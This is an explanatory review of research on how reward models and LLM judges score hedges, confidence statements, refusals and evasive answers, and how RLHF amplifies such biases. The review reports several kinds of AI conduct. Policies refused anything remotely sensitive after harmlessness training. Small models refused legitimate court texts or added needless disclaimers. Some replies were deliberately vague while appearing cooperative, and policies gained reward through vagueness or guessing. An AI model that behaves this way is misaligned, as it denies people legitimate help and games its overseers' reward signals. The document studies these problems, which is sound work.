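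Resemblance covers everything that makes a text more predictable to one language model than to others, including its vocabulary, its layout and the points it makes, so it isn't specific to formality. The negative correlations also show that reward models don't favor every language model's style. If most of these language models write formally by default, formality can't distinguish the favored styles from the others.

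Even a weak preference could matter when a reward model favors the style of the policy it trains. Fein and colleagues warn that the policy might then receive higher rewards regardless of how good its answers are, and they suggest that developers consider this when pairing reward models with policies. They couldn't test for resemblance to OpenAI or Anthropic models because the method requires the probabilities a model assigns to each word.

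## Do reward models favor hedged answers or mark them down?

Reward models usually score hedged answers lower, even when the answer is wrong and a hedge would help the reader. This is the strongest evidence that they don't favor cautious institutional prose as a whole, since hedging is central to that style. The size of the penalty varies. A hedge often decides which of two one-line answers scores higher, but with the most robust models it rarely reverses the ranking of two chat answers that differ clearly in quality.

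### Scoring an opening phrase

Zhou and colleagues hid an AI agent's answers to see which opening words people would rely on. They also scored such openings with a reward model, a DeBERTa model that the OpenAssistant project had trained on human feedback. Each prompt asked for the capital of a country, and each reply was only an opening such as "I think it's", with no city named. Across 183 question-opening pairs, plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

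The gap between plain openings and hedges is 5.89, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means people would be expected to choose the plain opening 99.7% of the time (sigmoid(5.89) ≈ 0.997). Strengtheners would beat hedges 94% of the time but lose to plain openings 96% of the time. The reward model therefore scored replies highest when they made no mention of confidence, rather than simply favoring confident wording.

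The training labels don't justify such a large gap. In the datasets behind this reward model, raters chose plain answers only about 9% more often than hedged ones. If wording were the only difference, this preference would correspond to a reward gap of at most about 0.2.

Much of the discrepancy probably comes from testing incomplete replies. Reward models learn from complete answers, so a reply that stops after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" is unlike almost anything in their training data. When Fein and colleagues later gave the same DeBERTa model complete answers, it penalized hedges much less consistently.

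### Adding a confidence score

A writer can also express confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 2" to the end of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is labeled as better. They picked low scores at random from 0 to 3 and high scores at random from 7 to 10. An instruction before the prompt explained the scale.

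Leng and colleagues first compared two copies of each answer, one with a high score and one with a low score. The reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B consistently favored the copy with the high score, for both better and worse answers. So did Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained directly on preference data, whose probabilities can serve as rewards. They then gave the better answer a low score and the worse answer a high one. Both models chose the worse answer much more often than without the scores.

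Favoring high confidence in a good answer is reasonable, so only the results for the worse answers show a fault. But a worse answer isn't always false, because RewardBench also covers chat and safety.

Some of the low confidence scores also make little sense. One sensible explanation of how to detail a car ends with a confidence of 2 out of 10, which a reader might reasonably find unhelpful. Without the instruction that explained the scale, the other reward models that Leng and colleagues tested still tended to favor high scores, but less strongly.

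Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence, rather than a number, to correct answers and recorded which version each of five reward models scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model would prefer higher confidence on the questions it gets right than on those it gets wrong. The rank correlation between the confidence level a model preferred and whether it got the question right, which would be 1 if they matched perfectly, ranged from 0.001 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B. The better models' preferences therefore contained only a little information about their own reliability.

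### Hedged right answers against direct wrong ones

In their main experiment, Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models follow their ideal ranking, in which right answers always beat wrong ones and a hedge helps only a wrong answer. They took questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks covering mathematics, academic subjects, reasoning and general knowledge. The direct and hedged versions of each answer differed only in their openings, which were "The answer is" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

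The first two columns of numbers below are averages over the four benchmarks. The last column shows how much less often the reward model ranked the correct answer above a direct wrong one once the correct answer was hedged.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer | Loss of accuracy from the hedge, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
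| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |

Under the ideal ranking, the models would prefer the hedged wrong answer to the unhedged one almost every time, and the first column would be close to 100%. All five models preferred the unhedged wrong answer overall, and they did so in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers, where it preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time.

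Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. Three of the five models then chose the direct wrong answer more often than the hedged correct one. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but it was close to guessing even without hedges.

A policy trained on such scores would rarely gain by hedging, which is the opposite of what a preference for caution would produce.

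Fein and colleagues also tested whether the penalty for hedging depends on whether the reward model can identify the correct answer. They separated the questions on which it ranked the direct correct answer highest from those on which it didn't. On MMLU, the benchmark of academic subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time in the first group and 98.6% in the second, so its penalty barely depended on whether it could answer the question. AllenAI-Llama-8B did much better on PlausibleQA, where the figures were 84.6% and 23.5%. It usually scored the hedge higher when it failed to identify the correct answer, as a calibrated model should.

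All five models rejected hedged wrong answers most consistently in mathematics, where Skywork-Llama-8B preferred them only 0.7% of the time.

These results also suggest that the opening-phrase test exaggerated DeBERTa's bias. DeBERTa preferred the direct version of a correct answer between 49% and 79% of the time, depending on the benchmark and on whether it got the question right. If the gap were typically 5.89, it would have preferred the direct version nearly every time.

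The hedge adds seven words to each answer, and four of these models penalize padding in mathematics. Seven extra words probably can't explain a loss of more than 20 points, but a neutral opening of the same length would be a useful control.

### When a hedge is evidence of a mistake

A reward model might learn to penalize hedges because hedged answers are wrong more often. Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine language models from 2023. Most of the prompts asked the models to express their confidence. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

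The odds of being right were therefore about 2.4 times as high with a strengthener (53 to 47) as with a hedge (32 to 68). A rater who knew nothing about the subject would have good reason to choose the strengthened answer. A reward model trained on many such choices could learn to associate hedges with mistakes.

In their experiment, however, Fein and colleagues added the hedges themselves, so the wording carried no information about correctness. A reward model that still penalizes the hedges is applying a rule from its training data that doesn't hold here. The rule does the most damage when the reward model could have judged whether the answer was correct. It also doesn't account for why DeBERTa scored strengtheners so far below plain openings.

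### LLM judges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER to test whether LLM judges can ignore expressions of confidence when assessing correctness. In its first part, a judge sees a question and a reference answer, and decides whether a language model's answer is correct. GPT-4o added common hedges or strengtheners to the model's answers, and people then corrected unnatural wording.

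The table shows how often each judge gave the right verdict on 1,000 answers written by GPT-4, of which 844 were correct.

| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
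| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |

Llama-3-8B accepted nearly all the correct answers when they were plain but fewer than half when they were hedged, even though it was given the reference answer. It also appeared to get much better at spotting wrong answers when they were hedged. Both changes occurred because hedging made the judge more likely to reject any answer, whether right or wrong. On a test that contained only wrong answers, this bias would have looked like an improvement in accuracy.

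Larger judges were generally more robust, and Llama-3-70B lost only 3 points on correct answers. But size and general ability don't fully explain the differences, since GPT-4o lost 19 points and GPT-4 Turbo gained 2. The losses also varied with the source of the answers. On answers from Microsoft's New Bing, Llama-3-8B lost 25.8 points and GPT-4o lost 6.6.

Accuracy alone can hide some of a hedge's influence. EMBER therefore also reports

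verdict switch rate = share of verdicts that change from right to wrong + share that change from wrong to right

Hedging correct answers changed 47.4% of Llama-3-8B's verdicts and 4.2% of Llama-3-70B's. Counting changed verdicts is most useful when changes toward and away from the correct answer cancel out in the accuracy score. In one test that paired a correct answer with a wrong one, hedging both changed 22.1% of Llama-3-8B's verdicts but raised its accuracy by only 1.9 points.

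That comparison is from EMBER's second part, in which the judge has to choose the correct answer from a pair without a reference. The table shows accuracy on 823 pairs.

| Judge | Both plain | Correct hedged, wrong plain | Correct hedged, wrong strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
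| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 90.3% |

Every judge was less accurate when the correct answer had a hedge, and slightly more accurate when the wrong answer had a strengthener than when it was plain. Like DeBERTa, these judges favored plain statements over claims of certainty.

GPT-4o lost only 5 points here, compared with 19 when it graded GPT-4's correct answers one at a time. One possible reason is that some of EMBER's hedges are unusually strong. A strict grader could treat an answer that begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" as a failure to answer, even if the correct name follows. But a judge choosing between two answers can still identify the correct one.

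A third test comes closer to ordinary preference judgments. Llama-3-70B compared GPT-4o's and GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to instructions. Both answers, one or neither might be correct. It preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time when neither model hedged, but only 22.8% after hedges were added to GPT-4o's answers.

The same judge lost 3 points when it graded GPT-4's correct answers against a reference, 16.5 points when it had to identify the correct answer in a pair, and 35.8 points when it chose the better answer. These tests differ in other ways, but the pattern makes sense, because a hedge has more influence when both answers are correct and the judge can't use correctness to choose between them.

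People showed no such bias when they graded against a reference. Three people judged 100 plain answers, another three judged the same answers with strengtheners, and a third group judged them with hedges. Their accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%, a difference of one judgment out of 300. The sample is too small to rule out a loss of a few points like Llama-3-70B's, but large enough to rule out one like Llama-3-8B's. The raters agreed somewhat less on hedged answers, so hedging may have made individual cases harder to judge.

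### Longer answers and newer models

EMBER describes judges from 2024 or earlier. JudgeBiasBench has newer judges, includes reward models, and uses chat answers that people had compared for overall quality. To test the effect of assertiveness, Zhou, Huang and colleagues used a language model to make the better answer in each pair less assertive and the worse one more assertive. The table shows the share of originally correct choices that became wrong.

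| Model | Type | Correct choices reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2 | LLM judge | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | LLM judge | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LLM judge | 11.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | LLM judge | 35.3% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | LLM judge trained for grading | 68.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Reward model | 6.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | Reward model | 7.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | Reward model | 20.7% |
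| GRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 28.1% |

The strongest models reversed few of their choices. The two Skywork models reversed about 20 out of 300, and rewriting could have caused some of those reversals by accident. Prometheus did worst, even though it was trained specifically for grading.

Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B look much less biased here than in the experiment by Fein and colleagues, where a hedge lowered their accuracy by 27.1 and 23.1 points. The materials probably explain most of the difference. A hedge can be longer than a one-line answer, but it is a small part of a chat answer. The two chat answers being compared also differ in content, so if the better one leads by a wide margin, even a consistent penalty for hedging won't change the ranking.

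The benchmark's filtering with Gemini 2.5 Pro widens that margin. It kept 351 of the 500 assertiveness pairs and probably removed some of the close comparisons in which a hedge would matter most.

EMBER's judges chose wrong answers less often when a strengthener was added, so making the worse answer more assertive may also have counted against it. The test measures the combined effect of weakening one answer and strengthening the other, so its low reversal rates could understate the penalty for hedges alone.

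Judges newer than these can be very robust when they can answer the question themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 was robust in Yin and colleagues' test, which paired hedged right answers with confident wrong ones. But that test covers popular misconceptions, which come up often in language models' training data. The result is weaker evidence about questions a judge can't answer, where a hedge is more likely to affect its choice.

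Some methods detect that a reward model is sensitive to hedging without showing whether hedges raise or lower the score. BiasReducer, the correction method by Liu, Miao and colleagues, includes hedging among seven features that may influence a reward model. It ranks them partly by the absolute size of their association with the reward, so a high rank for hedging is not evidence that a reward model gives hedged answers higher scores.

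### Caveats that make an answer more accurate

The clearest results come from short factual answers with a stock phrase attached, often an admission of uncertainty. Institutional prose tends to hedge with impersonal wording spread through the text, such as "may", "in most cases" or "the prevailing view is". A reward model that penalizes "I'm not entirely sure" won't necessarily penalize impersonal hedges.

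Such qualifications can also change what an answer claims. "Ibuprofen is safe for most adults at the recommended dose" is a narrower claim than "Ibuprofen is safe", but more accurate, because some people with kidney disease or stomach ulcers should avoid the drug. The writer may be certain of the qualified sentence. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think ibuprofen is safe" expresses doubt and still leaves out these exceptions.

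The hedges added in EMBER and in Fein and colleagues' study don't change whether an answer is correct. That is the right way to isolate the effect of expressed doubt, but it can't show whether a reward model rewards a qualification that the answer needs. Comparing a model's scores for the three ibuprofen sentences would test this. If the qualified sentence scored highest and the doubtful one lowest, the model would be penalizing doubt rather than caution in general.

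The distinction matters most in medicine and law, where the right advice often depends on facts about the reader that the model doesn't have. On a contested question, the correct answer may be that experts disagree. Movva and colleagues found a contrast between noncommittal answers and answers that depend on personal circumstances, which suggests that people may react differently to these kinds of caution. A reward model could learn the same distinction, or it could learn to penalize all cautious wording.

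Grading instructions could also reverse the effect. A checklist for a medical question might include "says when to see a doctor". An LLM judge using it would give credit for the warning, while a reward model trained on general preferences might give it no credit or mark it down. Whether the warning improved the answer would still depend on how useful it was to the person asking.

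## When are refusals and evasive answers rewarded?

People usually mark a refusal down when they wanted an answer. Refusals do well when raters have to identify the more harmful of two replies, because a reply that gives no information is unlikely to do harm. A test that counts only right answers gives no credit for "I don't know", but a reward based on the share of claims that are true can favor an answer with very few claims.

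### Requests that people wanted answered

In the study by Hosking and colleagues, refusals lowered crowdworkers' ratings more than any other error, perhaps because people rarely miss one. Crowdworkers who checked the same answers agreed more about refusals (0.94) than about factual errors (0.64), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Satisfaction ratings followed a similar pattern in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), where people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less with hallucinations (made-up answers) and least with refusals. Hallucinations and refusals both leave people without the right answer, but only refusals make this obvious. Explaining refusals helped somewhat, raising average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 when they were infrequent.

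Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured how often refusals won votes in 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Pasch labeled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which was right 88% of the time on held-out answers. It separates ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or propriety, from technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as having no access to current news. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons and technical refusals 16%, while ordinary answers won 36%. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%.

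Voters were a little more tolerant of refusals when the request was plainly harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals. On those prompts, the refusal won 11% of votes and lost 43%. On the rest, which included lighthearted jokes and cheating in video games, it won 7% and lost 55%. But Arena voters judge responses to their own prompts, and someone who asks for harmful instructions presumably wants them, so these votes don't measure what a bystander would have preferred.

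Among ethical refusals, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher. Longer refusals often include an explanation or suggest an alternative, so voters may not have been responding to length alone. Answers that opened with a disclaimer but still attempted the task did much better than refusals, winning about a quarter of their comparisons with ordinary answers.

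Votes show which of two answers people prefer, but not what they do after a refusal. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compares how often users sent another message when the same model refused or answered near-identical prompts. Among the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise estimates, refusals reduced this rate by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven and had no detectable effect in six. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. But users don't always send another message because they are satisfied. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate seemed to rise after refusals, though not significantly, and Kireyev attributes this to users retrying the request.

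### How harmlessness labels came to reward evasion

Anthropic's early preference data was much more favorable to evasive replies. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers did two separate tasks. In one, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of two, and training then treated the other reply as the better one. The preferences from the two tasks differed so much that a reward model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other.

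"I can't answer that" is almost never the more harmful of two replies. Bai and colleagues think this reply was probably enough to get a very good score on these prompts. Refusing is also easy to learn, since the policy only has to detect a sensitive request. Earlier in the project, many of their policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

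The labels taught the policy little beyond how to refuse. Choosing the more harmful reply at each step made the conversation worse, so after the first turn the data contained few examples of a sophisticated reply to a dangerous request. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. To partly fix the problem, they trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

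Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) said that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts, and that reward models trained on this data probably did too. This is evidence from a developer that a reward model can favor evasion, and it suggests that the cause was the question raters were asked.

The researchers replaced the human labels for harmlessness with 182,831 comparisons by a language model, which judged replies to harmful prompts against a short list of written principles. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The researchers also changed the instructions for testing, telling crowdworkers that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained the problem over the evasive one.

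Raters following the new instructions gave a policy trained on the old labels lower harmlessness ratings late in its training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the policy was becoming more evasive. If so, evasiveness raised its reward but lowered its human ratings, because the two groups of raters had different instructions.

The researchers describe their new models as "virtually never evasive" but don't give a rate. With too much training, some of the models added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to provocative prompts. Penalizing evasion did not by itself prevent formulaic writing.

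### Judges and users on the same refusals

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compares LLM judges with human voters by giving the Arena comparisons to GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B with the standard MT-Bench judging prompt. The table shows how often refusals won and lost. The "decided" columns give the share of non-tied comparisons that the refusal won.

| Evaluator | Ethical: won | Ethical: lost | Ethical: won if decided | Technical: won | Technical: lost | Technical: won if decided |
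|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 8% | 51% | 14% | 16% | 46% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 38% | 27% | 59% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 32% | 24% | 66% | 27% |

GPT-4o picked ethical refusals almost four times as often as users did, but this overstates the difference because users declared far more ties and GPT-4o rejected ethical refusals about as often as users did. With ties excluded, ethical refusals still won more than twice as often with either judge as with users. The gap nearly disappears for technical refusals.

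Pasch also estimated the effects with a regression that adjusts for answer length, similarity to the prompt and whether the opposing answer was a refusal. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points when users judged, 23 when Llama did and 12 when GPT-4o did. For technical refusals, the drops were 20, 29 and 20 points, respectively. Users therefore penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both model judges penalized technical refusals more.

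With both judges, refusals of both kinds lost more often than they won. But a reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels would learn a weaker penalty for ethical refusals than one trained on users' votes. Pasch suspects that the judges' safety training taught them to approve of such refusals, but this data can't confirm that. A judge is right to prefer a refusal to bomb-making instructions, even if the user disagrees, but nobody checked which requests deserved a refusal, so the data also can't show whether the judges or the users were right.

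In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, each received 200 harmful prompts and complied fully or partly 21% of the time. When they refused, most models usually gave ethical reasons rather than citing their rules or a lack of ability. The refusals rarely included hedging, another form of caution. In a sample of 77 that people checked by hand, none contained a hedge to soften the refusal.

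### Vague answers in place of refusals

A model can also avoid a request without saying so. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people played users with either a benign or a malicious motive and rated eight replies each. The replies were full answers, flat refusals, refusals with a reason, offers of a safer topic, or what the researchers call partial compliance. Partially compliant replies are evasive because they appear cooperative but are "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete".

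People liked full answers best, whatever motive they were assigned. Their next choice was the vague reply, which lowered their ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal. But when Zheng and colleagues scored the same kinds of reply with five reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge, the vague reply often came last among the four ways of not fully answering.

When a harmless-looking question came with a malicious motive, most of the reward models switched from favoring full or partial answers to favoring flat or explained refusals. They agreed less on questions that looked harmful in themselves. Two of the five ranked full answers highest even when the stated motive was malicious, while others ranked them lower. How often a policy refuses could therefore depend heavily on which reward model its developer chose.

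These results seem to conflict with the finding by Bharadwaj and colleagues that reward models tend to favor vague answers. One reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, was in both studies. But the vague answers in that experiment were broad, whereas the vague replies here withheld what the user had asked for, so reward models may favor broad answers without favoring evasive ones.

People's preference for the vague reply is also hard to interpret. They had no real need for the information, and they may not have noticed what was missing from a reply that looked cooperative. Someone who relied on it might be less pleased later.

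Developers have proposed partial answers that don't require this pretense. In 2025, OpenAI researchers argued for "safe completions", which Li and colleagues describe as addressing the user's underlying need without giving harmful details. For a question about mixing cleaning products, such a reply might explain which combinations are dangerous and how to ventilate a room, but openly refuse, rather than evade, the part about how to produce a toxic gas. Anthropic's explained refusals had a similar purpose in 2022. In both cases, the developer wants the policy to engage with the request, so a reward model that gives its highest score to "I can't answer that" would work against that goal.

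### Refusals of harmless requests

A test of reward models has to include harmless prompts to detect a general preference for refusals. A reward model that always scores the refusal higher will be right on every harmful prompt and wrong on every harmless one, so its overall accuracy will be 50% if half the prompts are harmful and 80% if 80% are. Reporting accuracy separately for harmful and harmless prompts would expose this preference. It also helps to include different ways of declining. Some of the 217 new comparisons that Bai and colleagues wrote for *Constitutional AI* pair an evasive reply with a harmless and helpful one, and count the evasive reply as the wrong choice.

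Models differ greatly in how often they refuse court documents, which describe crimes for legitimate reasons. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested four small models on 1,652 paragraphs of facts from judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, in English, French and German. Llama 3.1 8B refused 19.0% of the time without any added context. Adding a prefix that referred to the supreme court raised this to 40.3% overall and 69.0% in English. Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3 8B almost never refused, with or without the prefix. Safety training therefore doesn't inevitably make models refuse harmless legal texts often, although these figures don't show what part reward models played.

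Unneeded caveats are harder to count than refusals. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) used three LLM judges to check translations and summaries of criminal-law texts. By majority vote, the judges classed 6.4% of the translations and 7.2% of the summaries as refusals. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges' agreement was about 0.98 for refusals but only 0.75 to 0.80 for disclaimers about the content. A developer who wants to penalize needless disclaimers would have to use these noisier labels.

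### Grading "I don't know"

Questions with a known answer, by contrast, are usually scored in a way that rewards guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever a model's confidence is above zero. At 30% confidence, for example, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none.

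Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for mistakes and stating the rule in the question. If the test wants an answer only when the model is more than t confident, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With confidence p, the expected score of a guess is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The table works it out for a model that is 30% confident.

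| Confidence threshold, t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess | Expected score of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.3 − 6.3 = −6.0 | 0 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula makes it 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but even its rubric might score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. Training creates the same incentive to guess whenever a policy is rewarded only if a program confirms its answer, because a refusal then gets no more reward than a wrong answer.

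This kind of grading discourages models from declining to answer or answering too vaguely to count. A model asked for a date gets no credit for "sometime in autumn", even if it can't be more specific. The grading doesn't necessarily discourage hedges, because a grader that checks only the date can give full credit to "I'm not sure, but I think it's September 30".

### Rewarding only the truth of what an answer says

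Penalizing mistakes can go wrong if nothing rewards completeness. Suppose a developer scores long answers by precision, the share of their claims that are true, and a policy can include any of three claims, which have a 95%, 80% and 60% chance of being true. In the second column of figures, each true claim instead earns one point and each false one loses three.

| Claims included | Expected precision | Expected points |
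|---|---|---|
| The 95% claim | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| The 95% and 80% claims | 0.875 | 1.0 |
| All three | 0.783 | 0.4 |

Precision is highest for the shortest answer, so rewarding it discourages the policy from adding a claim that is 80% likely to be right, however useful that claim is. The points favor including that claim and omitting the one that is 60% likely to be right, as a 75% confidence threshold requires. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. A precision reward that counts an answer without claims as perfect would give that model the highest possible score.

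A policy can also raise its precision by making its claims vaguer. "Sometime in autumn" is more likely to be true than "September 30", and a score that counts each as one claim doesn't penalize the lost information. Such a score would reward the general claims of institutional prose, whether or not raters like how they sound.

Precision doesn't always reward shorter answers either. If the policy keeps all three claims and adds seven truisms, such as "many factors can affect the outcome", its expected precision rises from 0.783 to 0.935. The truisms would also add seven points under the other scoring rule. Penalizing errors is therefore not enough, and a grader also has to check whether each claim helps answer the question.

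## Does training on these rewards make a model's writing polished and evasive?

In one experiment that changed only the reward, training on a biased reward model made a language model wordier. Training on preference data also makes models less likely to match a user's informal style. Trained models tend to write dense, noun-heavy prose, but demonstrations may contribute to this as much as rewards do. The evidence on evasion is weaker, and it's still unclear whether training on reward models makes writing vaguer. Early harmlessness labels probably encouraged refusals, while more general preference training seems to have replaced hedges with confident wording.

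### How optimization enlarges a small bias

RLHF usually rewards high scores and penalizes moving away from the reference policy, which is the model as it was before this stage of training. For each prompt x, training tries to maximize

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over the answers y that the policy π writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, π_ref. A smaller β makes moving cheaper. The policy that maximizes this objective is

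π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can rewrite the objective as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). Only the second term depends on π, and the divergence in it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*.

Suppose a formal and a plain answer are equally good, but the formal one scores 0.5 higher. Optimization multiplies the odds of the formal answer by exp(0.5/β). At β = 0.1 that is exp(5), or about 148, so a 50/50 split becomes about 99% formal and 1% plain.

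| β | Odds multiplied by | Formal share, starting from 50% | Formal share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means 62% of people would prefer the formal answer. Starting from an even split, a policy trained at β = 1 would write formally 62% of the time, matching that share. At β = 0.1, the 38% who prefer plain answers would almost never get one.

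The formula also shows when a style bias harms accuracy. If formality adds 0.5 to the reward for both right and wrong answers, and the policy can write either kind formally, the bonus cancels out of the odds of being right, so the policy becomes formal without becoming less accurate. Accuracy falls if the rewarded style is more common in wrong answers than in right ones. A bonus for vagueness is worse, because the policy can get it only by leaving out content.

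Real training stops short of this optimum. Developers run a limited number of updates, and the policy learns only from answers it generates. If it writes formally 1% of the time and samples eight answers per prompt, 92% of prompts will produce no formal answer to reward. Late in training, few plain answers are left to compare with the formal ones. The general direction still matches the formula. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), as a policy was trained on the reward model ArmoRM, its probabilities for the first token of an answer became steadily more concentrated.

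Best-of-n sampling has a milder effect because it only chooses among answers the policy already writes. Suppose half of those answers are formal, formality adds 0.5 to the reward, and the rest of the reward varies with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-16 would then return a formal answer about 71% of the time, and best-of-256 about 81%. Full optimization at β = 0.1 would give 99%.

### A controlled test of wordiness

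The *BiasReducer* experiments provide direct evidence of this effect. Liu and colleagues trained two small policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The rewards came from a reward model based on Mistral-7B. In a parallel run, they used a version of the same reward model edited to depend less on style. Both runs used the same starting policy, prompts, KL penalty and schedule.

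After 80 rounds of training, the policies answered 100 new prompts, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers. The verbosity column shows the share of answers it considered unnecessarily long.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Mean length, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 285 |
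| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 291 |

Training with the original reward model made Qwen's answers 21% longer, with almost no gain in quality. Qwen's verbose answers rose from 53 to 74 out of 100, which is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts, but Llama's increase from 66 to 70 could easily be. Both policies gave shorter answers when trained with the edited reward model, which is good evidence that the original rewards caused the extra length.

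This reward model is probably worse than most. Of the five that Liu and colleagues tested, it was the least accurate on RM-Bench's hard setting and agreed least often with Arena users who had chosen the shorter answer. The researchers also describe only one pair of runs per policy, so chance differences between runs could explain part of the gap.

In best-of-n sampling with the original reward model, length changed much less. Increasing n from 16 to 256 raised the mean length of the selected answers from 246 to 265 words for Qwen and from 263 to 267 for Llama.

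The experiment didn't test the rest of the institutional style. Liu and colleagues report results for quality, verbosity, length and sycophancy, but not for formality, vagueness or refusals. They also asked the judge to flag unsupported confidence, which would have been useful evidence about hedging, but don't report the results.

### A denser and more formal register

Most evidence about register comes from comparing models before and after all of their later training. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) used 12,000 human texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They gave each model about 500 words of a text and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared how often 66 grammatical and rhetorical features appeared in the model's continuation and in the human author's.

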